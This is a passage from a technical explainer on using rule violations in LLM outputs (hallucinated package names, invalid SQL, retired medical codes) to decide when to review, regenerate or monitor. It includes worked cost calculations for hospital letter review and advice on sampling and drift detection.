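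The main risk is a faulty checker. In *Names Can Hurt*, most of the checker's mistakes came from Python packages that are installed under one name and imported under another, such as "opencv-python", which programs import as "cv2". When a name is not in the registry, the checker now looks it up in a list of 24 such pairs. A second program then examines the package's details, such as whether it lists any maintainers. It also does this for names that are in the registry, so an attacker who registers "cv2" does not automatically pass.

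A lookup can also fail because of a network fault. Churilov used two methods to look up each name and counted it as absent only if both failed in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. If the methods disagreed, the name counted as unknown. A live system can't wait 12 hours, but it can treat "unknown" differently from "absent". Rules that only sound strict need similar care because they can reject correct outputs. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) counts a query as executable only if it runs and returns rows. A system that deleted all other queries would lose correct ones that return no rows because no matching records exist.

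If the system generates the output again, it helps to tell the model what was wrong. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) describes a checker that compares a query with a stored list of the database's tables and columns before running it. The checker identifies the exact invalid name, while a general error message from the database may not. Regeneration can also break something that was right. *SQLens* (2025) tested various error signals on queries from one system, and acting on any of them fixed more queries than it broke. Acting on one signal, a model's review of the query, fixed 10 queries and broke 3. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) instead triggers a new attempt when uncertainty is high, which can also catch programs that violate no rule.

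Distrusting the whole output requires the most specific evidence, because a failed check that predicts other errors in one domain may not predict them in another. After repair, the GPT-4 programs that had failed a check were much worse than its other programs on the long data-science tasks in DS-1000, but better on the short requests in ODEX. A company that had tested only the long tasks would have thrown away good answers to the short requests.

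A reviewer may not need to read the whole output. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, describe a program by their company, Cleanlab, that gives each field of a structured output its own trust score. A reviewer could start with the field that broke a rule and then check the others in order of score. Such scores need testing on the inputs the system will receive. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) reports that, on unfamiliar databases, rejecting low-confidence queries caught most errors but also discarded many correct ones.

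### When is a review worth its cost?

In the earlier invented example of a common cause, 47% of outputs with a violation also contained another error, compared with 9% of outputs without one. Suppose that a review costs 1 unit and finds every error, and that each output with an undetected error costs 10 units. Without a review, the expected loss is

flagged output: 0.47 × 10 = 4.7 units

unflagged output: 0.09 × 10 = 0.9 units.

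Reviewing an output costs 1 unit. This is worthwhile for a flagged output, where the review saves 4.7 units, but not for an unflagged one, where it saves 0.9, slightly less than the review costs. In general, a review is worthwhile if the chance of an error exceeds the cost of the review divided by the cost of an undetected error. Here, that threshold is 10%.

The next table applies this to the example's 100,000 outputs, of which 3,900 had a violation. A review still costs 1 unit.

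| Cost of an undetected error | Review nothing | Review flagged outputs | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **21,000** | 21,210 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 52,500 | **47,175** | 100,000 |
| 10 | 105,000 | **90,450** | 100,000 |
| 12 | 126,000 | 107,760 | **100,000** |
| 20 | 210,000 | 177,000 | **100,000** |

The violation affects whether the hospital should review a letter only if an undetected error costs between about 2.1 and 11.1 times as much as a review. If an error costs less than that, no letter is worth reviewing, and if it costs more, the hospital should review every letter and can at most use the violation to decide which to review first.

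Human reviewers also miss errors. If they find only 80% of them, the threshold rises from 10% to 12.5%. Reviewing flagged outputs would still be worthwhile as long as reviewers found at least about 21% of the errors.

Confidence scores could improve the decision further. Suppose the least confident quarter of the unflagged outputs had an error rate of 20%, and the others about 5%. Reviewing that quarter as well would cost 24,025 units and prevent losses of 48,050, which would reduce the total in the third row from 90,450 to 66,425. In this example, using confidence scores saves more than using violations, because only 3.9% of outputs contain a violation.

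### How to measure the lift

The percentages used in a real decision have to come from the system's own outputs. A simple random sample of 600 from the 100,000 outputs would be inefficient because it would include only about 23 with a violation. It is better to sample flagged and unflagged outputs separately, for example 200 flagged and 400 unflagged. If the measured error rates were 47% and 9%, their 95% margins of error would be about 7 and 3 percentage points.

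That is precise enough to justify reviewing the flagged outputs, since 47% is far above the 10% threshold, but not to decide whether to review the others. Distinguishing 9% from 10% would take about 3,100 labelled outputs, which may not be worth the effort. If the true rate were 11%, skipping a review would lose only 0.1 units per output on average.

As in any fair test of lift, the score should exclude the violating item and account for differences in length. A program should remove the item before anyone labels the sample, because reviewers who saw it might judge the rest more harshly. The program can also delete one random item from each unflagged output to keep the groups comparable.

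The next step is to compare flagged and unflagged outputs within bands of similar difficulty. A hospital could group its letters by medical specialty, length or the model's confidence. If the difference disappears within the bands, the hospital can use the bands to decide which letters to review and ignore the violation. With enough data, a logistic regression can make a similar comparison:

log odds of another error = a + b × confidence + c × violation,

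where "violation" is 1 for flagged outputs and 0 for the rest. The value e^c is the factor by which a violation multiplies the odds of another error among equally confident outputs. In the invented example, a violation multiplies the odds by about 9 overall, but by 1 among inputs of the same difficulty. If the estimate of c is close to zero and precise, the violation adds nothing to confidence. If it is close to zero but imprecise, the sample was too small.

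The hospital should repeat the measurement whenever the model, prompt, decoding software or checker changes, and whenever new kinds of input appear. If unfamiliar letters pushed the overall error rate to 50% while the rate among flagged letters stayed at 47%, the lift would fall below 1, and discarding the flagged letters would slightly raise the error rate among the rest.

A system that deletes or regenerates flagged outputs destroys the evidence needed to evaluate that policy, unless it keeps some of the originals. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos et al., 2025) describes a similar problem in business, where a company that acts on every prediction can't observe what would have happened otherwise. One team therefore made predictions for a small part of its traffic without acting on them. For generated text, storing a random sample of the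 original outputs and labeling them later is enough.

### Watching the violation rate

Leest and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 people who monitor machine-learning systems in banking, financial and industrial technology, and online retail. Most of these systems make predictions, such as which customers will respond to an offer, so the findings apply only indirectly to generated text.

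Participants in only two of the seven sessions used explicit domain rules, such as checking that a customer's age was between 0 and 120. In five sessions, much of the knowledge of what counts as a correct output existed only in people's heads. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one participant said. Teams in six sessions tracked summary figures, such as the share of positive predictions. One team expected that share to stay at about 5%, so a jump to 20% would indicate a problem with either the customer population or the model, even if no single prediction broke a rule.

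The rate of violations can work in the same way. In the common-cause example, the model was "lost" on 10% of inputs and 3.9% of outputs contained a violation. If the share of such inputs doubled to 20%, the violation rate would rise to 6.8% and the rate of other errors from 10.5% to 16%. A hospital that produced 1,000 letters a day would see about 68 violations instead of 39. Chance would normally change the daily count by no more than about 12, so the hospital could notice the increase within a day, without checking any diagnoses. If violations were equally common on easy and hard inputs, the count would not change.

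Too many alarms can make monitoring useless. Participants in two sessions complained of false positives, and one team reduced them by reacting only when several signals changed together, such as the share of missing values in an input and the pattern of predictions. A hospital could wait to react until violations rose and average confidence fell. It would then catch some real problems late or not at all, especially with a model like Qwen3.8-27B, whose violations were unrelated to its confidence.

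The violation rate can rise because the inputs have changed, because the provider has updated the model, or because a new edition of the code catalogue has retired codes that the model still uses. To tell these causes apart, the hospital can regularly run a fixed set of old letters through the system. If the violation rate on the old letters is unchanged, the new letters are probably different. If it has also risen, running the previous version of the checker on the same outputs will show whether the checker or the model changed.
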